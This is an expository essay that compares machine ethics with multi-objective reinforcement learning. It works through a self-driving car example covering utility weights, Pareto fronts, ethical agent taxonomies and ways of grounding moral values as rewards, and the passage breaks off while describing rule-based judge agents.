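# What makes an artificial agent ethically aligned with its user: machine ethics and multi-objective reinforcement learning compared

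## Learning agents, reward vectors and the two fields

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can behave acceptably by an ethical standard that people have chosen. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error to balance several goals according to a person's preferences. Both fields are relevant to software that acts on behalf of a particular person, the user, which is increasingly common and affects other people as well. An ethically aligned agent serves its user's values and preferences and also behaves acceptably by a stated ethical standard. MORL mostly helps with serving the user, and machine ethics with meeting the ethical standard.

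Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and one example, a self-driving car, is enough to explain it. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a workshop review by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), uses the car as its running example. The car's passenger cares about speed, saving money and a comfortable ride.

### Learning from one reward

Reinforcement learning divides the drive into steps. At each step the car is in some state (where it is, how fast it is going, what the road ahead looks like) and takes an action, such as braking or accelerating. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a number that measures how good the step was. No one tells the car which action would have been right, so it has to learn by trying actions and keeping those that bring more reward. This means it must sometimes try an action that looks worse than the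 best one it knows.

What the car ends up with is a policy: a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each available action. Grabbing the largest reward at every step makes a poor policy, since a fast approach to a bend may pay now and cost a lot three seconds later. The agent therefore maximises the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

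G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts about 35% as much. Traffic and chance make the return vary from drive to drive, so the value of a policy is its expected return, the average over the drives it could produce.

This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a probability distribution over starting states, the discount factor and the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

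One classic algorithm, Q-learning, shows how experience turns into a policy. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small number that sets the learning rate. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest entry. The whole procedure depends on being able to rank the entries. Because numbers have an order, there is always a best action or a tie.

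### From a number to a vector

The usual approach is to combine the passenger's three concerns into one number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how an engineer might do this for a hydroelectric reservoir. The engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power generated and a penalty for each step in which farmers go short of water. The engineer then trains the agent, looks at what it does, changes the numbers and trains it again until the behaviour seems acceptable.

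They have several objections to this routine. The engineer sees only the few weightings tried and stops at an acceptable one, which may be far from the best. The effects of changing a weight are hard to predict, since doubling the reward for power may not double the power output. The engineer also ends up deciding how much flood risk to accept in exchange for electricity, which should be a government's decision. A single score is little help in explaining the agent's choices afterwards, some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, and the agent needs retraining when people change their minds.

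As evidence that the loss is real, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of the same control problem, a clutch that must engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several explicit trade-offs between time and torque loss, and some of the resulting policies outperformed those of the first. Two studies of one machine part are weak evidence for a general claim, but the argument about who should decide does not depend on them.

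MORL uses a multi-objective Markov decision process, which differs from the definition above only in its reward function. This function gives a reward vector, a list with one number for each objective. For the car, the list is (speed, cost saving, comfort). Returns and values are also vectors, with each component added up separately.

With that small change, there may no longer be a highest reward. Suppose the car comes to a speed bump and can either brake or accelerate. In the example from Deschamps and colleagues, braking gives a reward of (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating gives (5, −0.2, −1). Accelerating is better for speed, braking is better for money and comfort, and the two vectors alone don't determine which is better overall. Q-learning can't proceed here because, as Chaput (2022) notes in *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, vectors have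 no maximum in the ordinary sense.

### What the user's weights do

A utility function supplies the missing order. It turns a vector into one number and so states how the objectives trade off for a given user. The simplest kind is linear. Each objective gets a weight, no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and the utility is the weighted sum:

u(r) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

The passenger in the example wants to save money, is in no hurry and has a bad back, and so chooses weights of 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for cost saving and 0.4 for comfort. Braking then has a utility of 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 1, and accelerating has a utility of 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × (−1) = 0, so the car should brake. A passenger who is late for a train might choose weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, and the car should then accelerate, even though the two reward vectors are the same.

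| Action at the bump | Speed | Cost saving | Comfort | Utility, weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | Utility, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Accelerate | 5 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 | 2.76 |

If the first passenger raises the weight on speed and keeps the other two weights in the same proportion to each other, the car switches to accelerating early, once the weight on speed passes roughly 0.24.

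Hayes and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the total. Deschamps and colleagues describe it less exactly, as the importance of an objective. The difference matters because the designer picks the units. If the designer had graded speed on a scale three times as large, braking would be worth 0.92 to the first passenger and accelerating 1, and the car would speed over the bump even though the passenger's weights had not changed. The weights can therefore be interpreted only together with the scales, which the passenger may never see.

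The example compares the rewards of one step, whereas the agent cares about the return. With linear weights this makes no difference to the method, because weighting each reward and then adding up gives the same total as adding up first and weighting afterwards. The designer can therefore collapse the reward vector at every step and hand the resulting number to an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning. (Non-linear utility functions, for instance one that looks only at the worst-served objective, lose this convenience.)

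Sceptics of the multi-objective approach are therefore right that a single reward is enough if the designer knows the user's weights in advance and the weights are linear and never change. Hayes and colleagues reply that these conditions often fail. Users may be unable to state their weights until they see the results, they may change their minds, or, as with the reservoir, many people with different stakes may have to agree.

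### Choosing without weights

Even when nobody can state the weights beforehand, the agent can rule out any policy that another policy Pareto-dominates. A policy π Pareto-dominates π′ if its value is at least as high on every objective (Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for all i) and higher on at least one (Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for some i).

Suppose the two vectors at the bump are the values of two driving policies, one gentle and one brisk. Neither dominates the other. A third, jerky policy with the value (−0.6, 0.1, 0.5) would be worse than the gentle one on all three objectives, so no user who likes speed, savings and comfort would have a reason to pick it, whatever weights they gave the three.

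The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. It is useful when little is known about the user, because it contains a best policy for any user whose utility rises with each objective. The agent can first learn the front, or one policy for each value vector on it. The user can then choose a policy and switch to another when circumstances change.

The front can be too large to compute, and with more than three objectives it is hard to draw, which makes it difficult for the user to pick a policy from it. Earlier work nonetheless took the front as the goal by default, which Hayes and colleagues call the axiomatic approach. They argue for a utility-based approach instead, which means finding out what there is to know about the user's utility, deciding which kinds of policy to allow, and only then working out which policies the agent needs to learn. For a user with linear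 weights, a smaller set than the full front is enough. Ropke's (2026) doctoral dissertation likewise treats the front as a solution for certain decision-makers and analyses alternatives that reflect preferences more directly.

### Where the two fields came from

MORL grew out of the mathematics of planning. White studied decision processes with several objectives in 1982, and in 2008 Barrett and Narayanan published a way to learn the best policies for all linear weightings of the objectives at once. Typical applications are reservoirs, wind farms and medical treatment. The problem is to find the policy that best serves a person, given their preferences among conflicting objectives. The objectives usually come from outside MORL, as does any judgement about whether the preferences are decent.

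Chaput traces the concern behind machine ethics to Norbert Wiener, who wrote around 1950 about the need to turn machines to humanity's benefit, and the name to a 1987 article by Waldrop. Allen, Varner and Zinser introduced the term "artificial moral agent" in 2000. The field grew faster from 2004, and a symposium in 2005 brought computer scientists and philosophers together (Anderson and Anderson, *The status of machine ethics*, 2007). *Machine Ethics*, an article Anderson and Anderson published the same year, gives the field's aim as ensuring that machines behave acceptably towards their human users, and perhaps towards other machines. The introduction to their 2011 book, also titled *Machine Ethics*, distinguishes this from ethics for the people who use machines. Machine ethics tries to give the machine itself ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it meets.

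Philosophers have long disputed which principles an agent should follow, and they usually sort the candidates into three families. Under consequentialism, an action is judged by its outcomes alone. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most happiness and well-being for everyone. Under deontology, the action itself is judged against duties or rules. Deontology is likely to forbid pushing a man off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, even to save five people on the track. In virtue ethics, the motive matters rather than the action, and an agent is ethical if it acts from values such as honour.

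Deschamps and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is closest to consequentialism, since an agent that maximises future reward chooses by consequences. They also suggest that MORL suits virtue ethics, with one component of the reward vector for each virtue. This second suggestion is weaker, because an agent that maximises a weighted sum of honesty and courage still ranks policies by their scores. It will give up some honesty for enough courage, which is not obviously how a person of good character thinks. Rules are hard to represent in a weighted sum for a similar reason. The agent will break a rule for a large enough gain elsewhere, unless the penalty exceeds anything it could gain.

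### What the weights leave out

Suppose that a child is about to step into the road beyond the speed bump. The passenger's weights determine how the car trades off speed, money and comfort, but none of the three numbers in the reward vector measures danger to the child. No choice of weights can therefore make the car slow down because of that danger. A safety objective would help, and *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto et al., 2026) includes one in its example of an autonomous vehicle. Someone still has to decide that safety belongs in the vector and how to measure it, and a passenger who can choose the weights freely could set the weight on safety to zero.

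Deschamps and colleagues wrote their review with this gap in mind. They propose four features that an ethical MORL agent should have, including following norms and taking account of other agents. The review grew into the first part of Deschamps's 2026 doctoral thesis. According to the summary in *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, published by LIRIS, his laboratory in Lyon, the work suggests that MORL is a suitable foundation for agents that act on their user's values and preferences, but that such agents need additional properties to be ethically aligned. The user's weights represent what the user wants, which leaves open what else would make the agent ethically aligned and how much of that multi-objective learning can provide.

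## What machine ethics asks of an ethically aligned agent

Researchers in machine ethics disagree about what a machine must be able to do before it counts as ethical. On the least demanding view, it only has to behave acceptably. Other researchers want it to reason from ethical principles, and some philosophers think that only a being with a mind could qualify.

### Acceptable by which standard?

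The least demanding definition comes from Anderson and Anderson, who want machines to behave acceptably towards people. Deschamps and colleagues also require the outcomes of that behaviour to be acceptable under an ethical framework that people have chosen. Under this second definition, whether a machine is ethically aligned depends heavily on which framework people choose, and not on how the machine arrives at its behaviour.

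Take utilitarianism. Anderson and Anderson describe a simple way to compute which action it favours. For each person affected, the machine multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2) by its duration in days and by its probability. It then adds up the results:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose the passenger is late for a train and a child is standing near the road. Accelerating gives a 90% chance of half a day's mild pleasure (intensity 1) at catching the train, and braking gives a 90% chance of half a day's mild displeasure (−1) at missing it. An injury would cause the child the worst displeasure on the scale (−2) for 100 days. If accelerating carries a 1% risk of injury, its total is 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 2 × 100 × 0.01 = −1.55. Braking totals −0.45, so the car should brake. If the risk is only 0.1%, accelerating totals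 0.25 and becomes the right action.

A deontologist could object that nobody may endanger a child to catch a train, whatever the odds. The car's behaviour would then be acceptable under one framework and unacceptable under the other, so "ethically aligned" means little until someone specifies the framework. Anderson and Anderson find utilitarianism inadequate because it can sacrifice one person's rights for a greater total good. They prefer the approach of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed several duties, each of which a stronger duty can override, but they admit that this approach needs a procedure for deciding which duty takes precedence. They report in their 2007 article that, in a limited domain, a machine could derive an ethical principle from examples of correct judgments and then act on it.

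### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted agents into four kinds by how ethical considerations enter into what they do. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) illustrates the four kinds with familiar machines, which have counterparts on the road.

| Kind of agent | Moor's example | A car of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent: its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | Any car, since any car can hurt someone |
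| Implicit ethical agent: its designers have built ethical considerations into it | A device that warns pilots of an approaching plane | A car with automatic emergency braking |
| Explicit ethical agent: it processes ethical information and works out what to do when principles conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories | A car that recognises a conflict between the passenger's hurry and the child's safety, and resolves it |
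| Full ethical agent: it also has consciousness, intentions and free will | A normal adult human | None |

Moor thinks researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ethical agents may never exist and he considers implicit ones too modest a goal for machines that are becoming more autonomous. Winfield writes in *How ethical is your ethical robot* that getting from ethical impact to implicit ethics is fairly easy, that explicit ethics is much harder, and that a huge gap separates explicit agents from full ones.

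A car trained by multi-objective learning is hard to classify in this scheme. If its reward vector includes safety and training leaves it with a fixed policy, the car is an implicit agent, because its designers have done all the ethical thinking. A car that keeps separate estimates for speed and safety, and combines them each time it acts, is closer to an explicit agent, because it weighs safety against speed. It still can't tell that a new kind of situation raises an ethical question. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, as it seems to be here.

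Anderson and Anderson give two reasons for preferring explicit principles. An agent that has them can justify its actions by citing them, and it can apply them in situations that its designers did not foresee. The first reason is strong because people can examine and dispute a principle if the car injures someone. The second is weaker because a bad principle also carries over to new situations. Asimov's first law, for example, forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Taken literally, the law might keep a car from driving at all, and Moor points out that it might lead a robot to block many of its owner's plans, since most plans involve some risk.

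### Moral agency without responsibility

Moor's scheme leaves open who is to blame when things go wrong. In the standard philosophical notion that Brey (2014) describes, a moral agent can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, other people expect it to keep to moral standards, and it is responsible for what it does. The car clearly fails the third condition, since blaming or punishing it would achieve nothing.

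*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) separates moral agency from responsibility. On their account, a moral agent needs no free will, feelings or other mental states. It has to be interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change its state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether an agent meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at.

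They treat morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For the car, the threshold might be a maximum speed of 20 km/h within ten metres of a child. A single breach would make the car evil, however much time it saved the passenger. Unlike a weight in a utility function, the threshold does not allow a gain elsewhere to compensate for a violation.

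The definition gives odd results when applied to learning systems. A car that is still learning on the road changes its own driving rules, so it counts as adaptable. If the manufacturer freezes the policy before selling the car, the car is no longer adaptable and so no longer a moral agent, even though it can hurt just as many people. An engineer who looks at the learning algorithm may also see one fixed rule where the passenger sees a car changing its habits.

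Another, more practical worry is that if a machine can be a moral agent, its makers might try to shift the blame for harm onto it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, examines whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Moor's more down-to-earth answer to the problem of blame is that people can treat a faulty robot as the cause of the harm and repair it. But if a car has harmed a child, someone still has to answer to the child's family after the car is repaired, and the obvious candidates are the people who designed, sold and used it.

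### Should anyone build moral machines?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examine the usual reasons for building moral machines, such as preventing harm, earning public trust and understanding human morality better, and find them unconvincing. They place the burden of proof on machine ethicists and argue that the development of commercial moral machines should stop until someone offers better reasons.

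The objection is persuasive when the reason given for machine ethics is that machines can hurt people. Automatic brakes, speed limiters and crash barriers prevent many injuries without any moral reasoning. A machine that can hurt people needs to be safe, but that is an engineering requirement, and engineers already have ways of meeting it.

Machine ethicists had replied to part of this before van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote. In their 2011 book, Anderson and Anderson argue that people cannot supervise an autonomous machine's every decision without losing the benefit of its autonomy, so the machine has to get ethical decisions right on its own. Moor adds that it need not be competent everywhere. A robot that distributes aid after a hurricane might have to decide whom to help first, and might do so more fairly than overworked officials. Safety engineering can't settle such a decision, because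 every option leaves somebody worse off.

Other critics say that a machine without consciousness can't act ethically. Moor replies that a chess program also lacks consciousness but still makes good moves. Anderson and Anderson distinguish doing the right thing, which a machine could manage, from being responsible for it, which may well require free will. These replies show that a car might reliably avoid causing pain to a child in the road, though not that it could understand what pain is.

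The objection therefore applies mainly to machines that companies sell as moral reasoners. An ethically aligned agent must serve its user and behave acceptably, but it can do both without being a moral agent in Brey's sense. How much ethical reasoning it needs depends on how often it will face choices that its designers could not settle in advance.

### Rules, learning and mixtures of the two

In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) say that designers should aim to build agents that act as if they were moral agents, a goal that avoids the dispute about minds. They discuss top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies, and argue that each needs its own criteria for success.

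In a top-down design, people write the ethics down as a moral theory or a list of rules, and the machine applies it. One advantage, Chaput explains in *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, is that engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the machine will stay within its rules. He describes an "ethical layer" by Bremner and colleagues in which one module produces plans and another checks them, rejects any unethical plan and asks for a new one. A car built this way might plan three routes past a school and discard the one that breaks the speed limit.

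Rules can conflict. In Chaput's example, two missiles are heading for a hospital and a military building, and a drone can stop only one of them. One rule requires it to protect lives and another to protect the country's defences. The car faces milder conflicts every day. For example, it may be unable to leave a cyclist enough room without crossing a solid line, so it has to break one of the two rules. Speed is also a problem. Wallach and Allen concluded in *Moral Machines* that top-down ethical theorising was computationally unworkable for real-time decisions.

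In a bottom-up design, the machine learns how to behave from experience or examples, much as a child does, instead of following fixed duties or prohibitions. It can learn things that are hard to write down, such as how to behave when a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb. But nothing stops it from learning the wrong lesson, and if the drivers it learns from roll through stop signs, it will probably do so too.

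Hybrid designs combine top-down and bottom-up approaches. For example, a self-driving car could learn its driving style within limits that a separate module enforces. *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), a chapter of Wallach and Allen's book, presents virtues as a natural hybrid because people can describe a virtue such as patience explicitly but acquire it by practice.

The best choice depends partly on how much the designers can foresee. A Yale Scientific article that draws on Wallach's work gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. If the robot has little autonomy and ethical sensitivity, its designers can list the difficult situations in advance, such as a patient refusing medication, and program a response to each. This becomes impossible as the robot grows more capable. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* reaches the compatible conclusion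 that designers should prefer top-down methods wherever ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. That would cover stopping at red lights, but not deciding how much to slow other traffic for the sake of a passenger's bad back.

MORL is partly bottom-up, because the agent learns by trial and error, and partly top-down, because its designers choose the objectives beforehand. For the car, it is more useful to ask which parts of its behaviour are fixed in advance, who fixes them and whether learning can override them. A plain weighted sum fixes only the list of objectives and their scales in advance.

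### What the agent should align with

"Aligned" has several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, treat alignment as a relation and ask what must be aligned with what. They find three main answers in AI research. Some researchers want systems to carry out their tasks reliably, as developers or users intend. Others want deployed systems to avoid making harmful social trends worse. A third group wants to prevent highly capable future systems from pursuing goals that harm people and taking control.

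These aims can conflict. Making a system more competent helps make it reliable, but it may worry researchers who fear takeover. Recommender systems can do exactly what their designers want by maximising clicks and still damage social cohesion. Cars that get their passengers to work on time could likewise fill quiet streets with fast traffic. An ethically aligned agent has to meet both the user's standard and the social one, and meeting one is no evidence that it meets the other.

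Aligning an agent with its user can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes a person's instructions, preferences, interests and values, among other possible targets. A passenger who tells the car to reach the station by eight, for example, is giving it an instruction.

- The instruction mentions only a place and a time, so a car that followed it literally could drive dangerously.
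- The passenger's preferences cover what they would choose among the available drives, for instance a slightly later arrival if it saves money.
- Their interests are what is good for them. Someone with a bad back may prefer the fast, bumpy road and regret it the next day.
- Their values include things they consider right or important, such as not endangering a child, whether or not they thought of this when they got in.

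A utility function in MORL represents preferences. Interests and values affect the car's behaviour only if the designer has included a suitable objective and the user gives it enough weight. Deschamps and colleagues also warn that people's choices can differ from their true preferences. For example, a passenger may pick the fast setting every morning because it comes first in the menu.

Some researchers reject preferences as the target of alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences fail to capture the full content of human values, and that using a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be compared on one scale. Jha and colleagues describe the view being criticised as assuming that preferences adequately represent what a system should optimise and that being rational is closely tied to satisfying them as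 far as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system.

This fits the car well. A good taxi driver lets the passenger choose the route and the temperature, but not whether to brake for a child. The standards of the role explain which matters the passenger's weights should govern. The weights are still needed, because the role leaves many choices open and the driver has to find out what this passenger wants. People can also find it hard to agree on the standards, particularly for machines whose role is new. Preferences have a practical advantage because one can ask a user about them.

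### A user's morals and an ethical standard

Teaching the agent the user's moral preferences along with the ordinary ones might close the gap. Etzioni and Etzioni proposed this in 2017 with their "ethics bot", a program that works out its user's moral preferences and makes the user's machines act on them. In the car, it might infer that the passenger cares about emissions and is willing to pay more for a cleaner route.

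Such a program would be useful wherever the law and common morality leave a choice open, as they do with many everyday decisions about money, privacy or the environment. It would also respect people's wish to decide for themselves. Moor similarly points out that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably want to choose it herself.

According to Deschamps and colleagues, Etzioni and Etzioni deal only with moral preferences and set aside norms such as the law. If a passenger sees nothing wrong with speeding past a school, an ethics bot that works perfectly will learn this and make the car do it. The car is then aligned with its user's preferences, and even with the user's moral views, but it is still dangerous to children. A more accurate bot makes this worse because it reproduces the passenger's recklessness more faithfully.

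An agent can also behave ethically by most standards and still serve its user badly. For example, a car might obey every traffic law and give way to everyone, but take the bumpy road each morning despite the passenger's bad back. An ethically aligned agent has to meet an acceptable ethical standard and also serve its user well, and someone must have decided which takes priority when the user's wishes conflict with that standard.

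### What researchers have built

Much of the research combines reinforcement learning with ethics without settling these questions. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) systematically reviewed this research in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They searched seven databases for "reinforcement learning" with terms such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" or "value alignment". From the 605 results, they selected relevant articles, conference papers and book chapters published before 4 January 2024. They report selecting 62 in the introduction but 48 in the method section, so the exact sample size is unclear.

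The reviewers then classified the papers by ethical theory and by learning method. The counts below come from their lists, where a few papers appear under more than one heading. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour.

| Classification | Group | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical theory | Values of human experts | 13 |
| Ethical theory | Deontology | 12 |
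| Ethical theory | Consequentialism | 11 |
| Ethical theory | Virtue ethics | 4 |
| Ethical theory | Unspecified | 5 |
| Learning method | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 14 |
| Learning method | Multi-objective | 13 |
| Learning method | Inverse, and variants | 7 |
| Learning method | Constrained or safe | 3 |
| Learning method | Partially observable environments | 2 |
| Learning method | Other | 5 |

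The figures for ethical theory rely heavily on the reviewers' inferences, because most papers did not state a theory. The reviewers generally counted a paper as consequentialist when it had no explicit rules or norms, so some of the eleven papers in that category may not reflect a considered commitment to judging actions by their outcomes.

Vishwanath and colleagues list 19 of 42 papers under multi-objective or inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't quite support their claim that most researchers used one of these methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the largest single group. Multi-objective learning is still prominent because researchers often add an ethical reward to the reward for the main task, which makes the problem multi-objective. Of the 42 papers, 22 put the ethics into the reward function.

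The reviewers also classify papers by whose ethics the agent follows. Many papers leave this unstated. The agent follows the designer's ethics in four papers and those of the algorithm's user in only two. The reviewers see some appeal in letting users decide, because each can fit the agent to their own ethical needs, but note that this moves responsibility from the developer to the user and could make the system tiresome to use.

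They also question whether some of the experiments are about ethics at all. In one common kind, an agent moving around a grid must avoid forbidden areas, which could just as well be a test of safe or constrained learning. In another experiment, a robot chef learns to cook what its owner likes. The chef might be very well aligned with its user, yet nothing in the task requires it to be ethical. Learning someone's preferences differs from meeting a moral standard, as the ethics bot also shows, but papers often use the same term for both.

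### Four features, and the need for more

Deschamps and colleagues propose four features for an ethical MORL agent, based on machine ethics and on what could go wrong if people used simple MORL algorithms in the real world.

The agent should be user-centred, helping users express what they want without burdening them with technical choices. A passenger, for example, shouldn't have to pick one policy from a front of several hundred. The agent should also adapt, because a passenger's priorities change in an emergency, a taxi has a new customer every half hour, and society may come to care about something that was not among the original objectives, such as environmental impact. It should follow norms, such as traffic law, and take account of other agents, both human and artificial, since the car shares the road with them.

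Deschamps and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they note that its parts can contradict each other, for example when a user wants something that a norm forbids. They also classified 13 methods that existed as of 2024 by these features and found that none had more than two. Some enforced norms and others served the user's preferences, but no method that enforced norms also learned what the user wanted.

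The four features also leave out some of what machine ethicists ask for. Anderson and Anderson want an agent that can justify its actions by a principle, and Moor wants one that can identify ethical information in a situation. A car could have all four features and still be unable to explain why it braked, or fail to notice an ethical problem that its designers never considered.

Deschamps, who calls for further properties in a 2026 thesis, links the risk of unsafe behaviour to two causes. The designer may have specified the objective wrongly, or the user and the agent may have different information. For example, the car's sensors may have detected the child while the passenger was looking at a phone. The passenger chose the weights that morning with only the train in mind, so in that case the weights are a poor guide to what the passenger would want the car to do now.

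## Turning moral values into rewards

A passenger can put a high weight on safety, but the weight has no effect until the car has a number for how safe each action is. Researchers call turning a value into a number "grounding". *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of value names and defines an alignment function for each one, which takes an option and returns a number for how far it promotes or harms that value. The grounding is the list of these functions.

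In one example, a driver chooses between two routes. The route through the city centre is short but congested, and scores −1.8 for efficiency (based on travel time) and −2.0 for sustainability (based on fuel). The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the centre and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to them. A grounding has to get the sizes of the differences right as well as the order of the options.

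Reinforcement learning also needs a numerical reward for every step, whereas people tend to judge whole journeys. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a route's alignment is the sum of the alignments of its road segments. This works for fuel and time, but less well if the passenger has promised to collect a friend on the way, because driving along any one segment doesn't by itself keep or break the promise. The reward can account for the promise only if the state records whether the car has made the stop.

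Once every step has a score for each value, the problem becomes one that MORL can solve. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a formal model in which each transition gets a score between −1 and 1 for each value. They want to find good protocols, such as a fire department's instructions for its crews. A protocol gives each action in each state a degree of recommendation from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (obligatory), so it has the same mathematical form as a policy. If the scores serve as rewards, a protocol's alignment with value i is

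alignment = (1 − γ) Vᵢ(π)

Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change any ranking, so the protocols that no other protocol dominates are exactly the policies on the Pareto front. The proof requires γ to be below 1 and the next state to depend only on the current state and action. It also takes the scores as given, so although MORL can find the best protocols for a grounding, the theorem can't establish that the grounding captures the value.

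The discount factor also affects how much each reward counts. In the firefighting example, γ is 0.7, and one protocol is to assess the scene, put out the fire in three steps and then rescue four people. The last rescue comes at the eighth step and counts only 8% as much as an immediate one. Waiting does not harm the occupants in this simulation, although discounting might be a rough way of representing the danger of delay.

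### Numbers written by hand

The simplest way to turn a moral value into a reward is for a designer to write down the scores, using their own judgement to produce a table or formula. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did this for professionalism and proximity, two values that fire departments say they hold. They define proximity as knowing and understanding the local society and territory, and how the incident affects them.

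| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | Up to 1, less in a fierce fire or poor visibility | 1 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | 0.6, or 0.3 if the equipment is not ready | 0.5 |
| Coordinate with other agencies | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Assess and plan | 1 | −0.5 |

(Pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty building, score −1 on both.)

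The proximity scores don't fit the definition very well. Assessing the scene is the action most likely to improve a firefighter's understanding of it, yet it has the lowest score because it takes time away from the rescue. In practice, the scores measure how directly an action saves people. That may be a better value for a firefighter to have, but it differs from the defined one, and an agent trained on these scores will learn it instead.

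Small mistakes are also easy to make. The professionalism score for an evacuation is supposed to fall when visibility is poor. In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' worked example, the fire is out and visibility is good, so the score should be 1, but they give it as 0.9. Either the figure is wrong or the formula lowers the score when visibility is good.

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical drone should lose 10 points for a minute's delay and not 50. They propose taking the number from a mathematical model that specialists already use. For a drone carrying a defibrillator to a cardiac arrest patient, their model gives the chance of survival after t minutes as

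0.549 × t^(−0.584)

This is about 55% after one minute, 21% after five and 14% after ten. An early minute therefore matters much more than a late one, and a flat penalty for each step would not reflect this difference.

They also tried a drone that drops aid after a disaster and one that crosses a game reserve. For the disaster, they used formulas that predict deaths, people affected and damage costs from an area's size, population and GDP. For the reserve, they used a standard model of predator and prey populations. They built five simulated grids for each of the three tasks and compared five hand-set rewards with one modelled reward on each grid, for a total of 90 experiments.

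In the game reserve, the agent with the modelled reward never disturbed the wildlife, while agents with hand-set rewards often did. In the disaster, the modelled reward beat the average hand-set reward on total damage relieved in four grids out of five, but some hand-set rewards did better. For the defibrillator, the modelled reward beat the hand-set average and matched the best hand-set reward.

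Rigley and colleagues acknowledge that a single programmer set all the hand-made rewards, which may have biased the comparison. A more serious problem is that they graded the agents with the same models that supplied the modelled rewards. An agent trained to maximise predicted survival should score well on it. The experiment is decent evidence that guessing rewards gives erratic results, but it can't show that the modelled rewards are closer to the right values.

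Using a model also leaves some moral choices to the designer. In the disaster task, Rigley and colleagues multiply predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs, so expensive property raises an area's priority when deaths and people affected are equal. For the defibrillator, they list four principles of healthcare ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting the patient's autonomy and treating people justly. But the reward includes only survival, so a patient's wish not to be resuscitated would have no effect on it.

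### Judges that apply moral rules

People often find it easier to say what was wrong with an action than to give it a numerical score. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques*, apply this idea to a simulated electricity grid. Each learning agent manages a building and decides how much energy to consume, store, give away, buy and sell. Four judging agents evaluate its decisions, one each for comfort, affordability, social inclusion and environmental sustainability.

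The input is a set of explicit rules for each judge. An action consists of six quantities, and at every step each judge marks each quantity as moral, immoral or neutral. It then computes a score:

score = moral verdicts / (moral verdicts + immoral verdicts)

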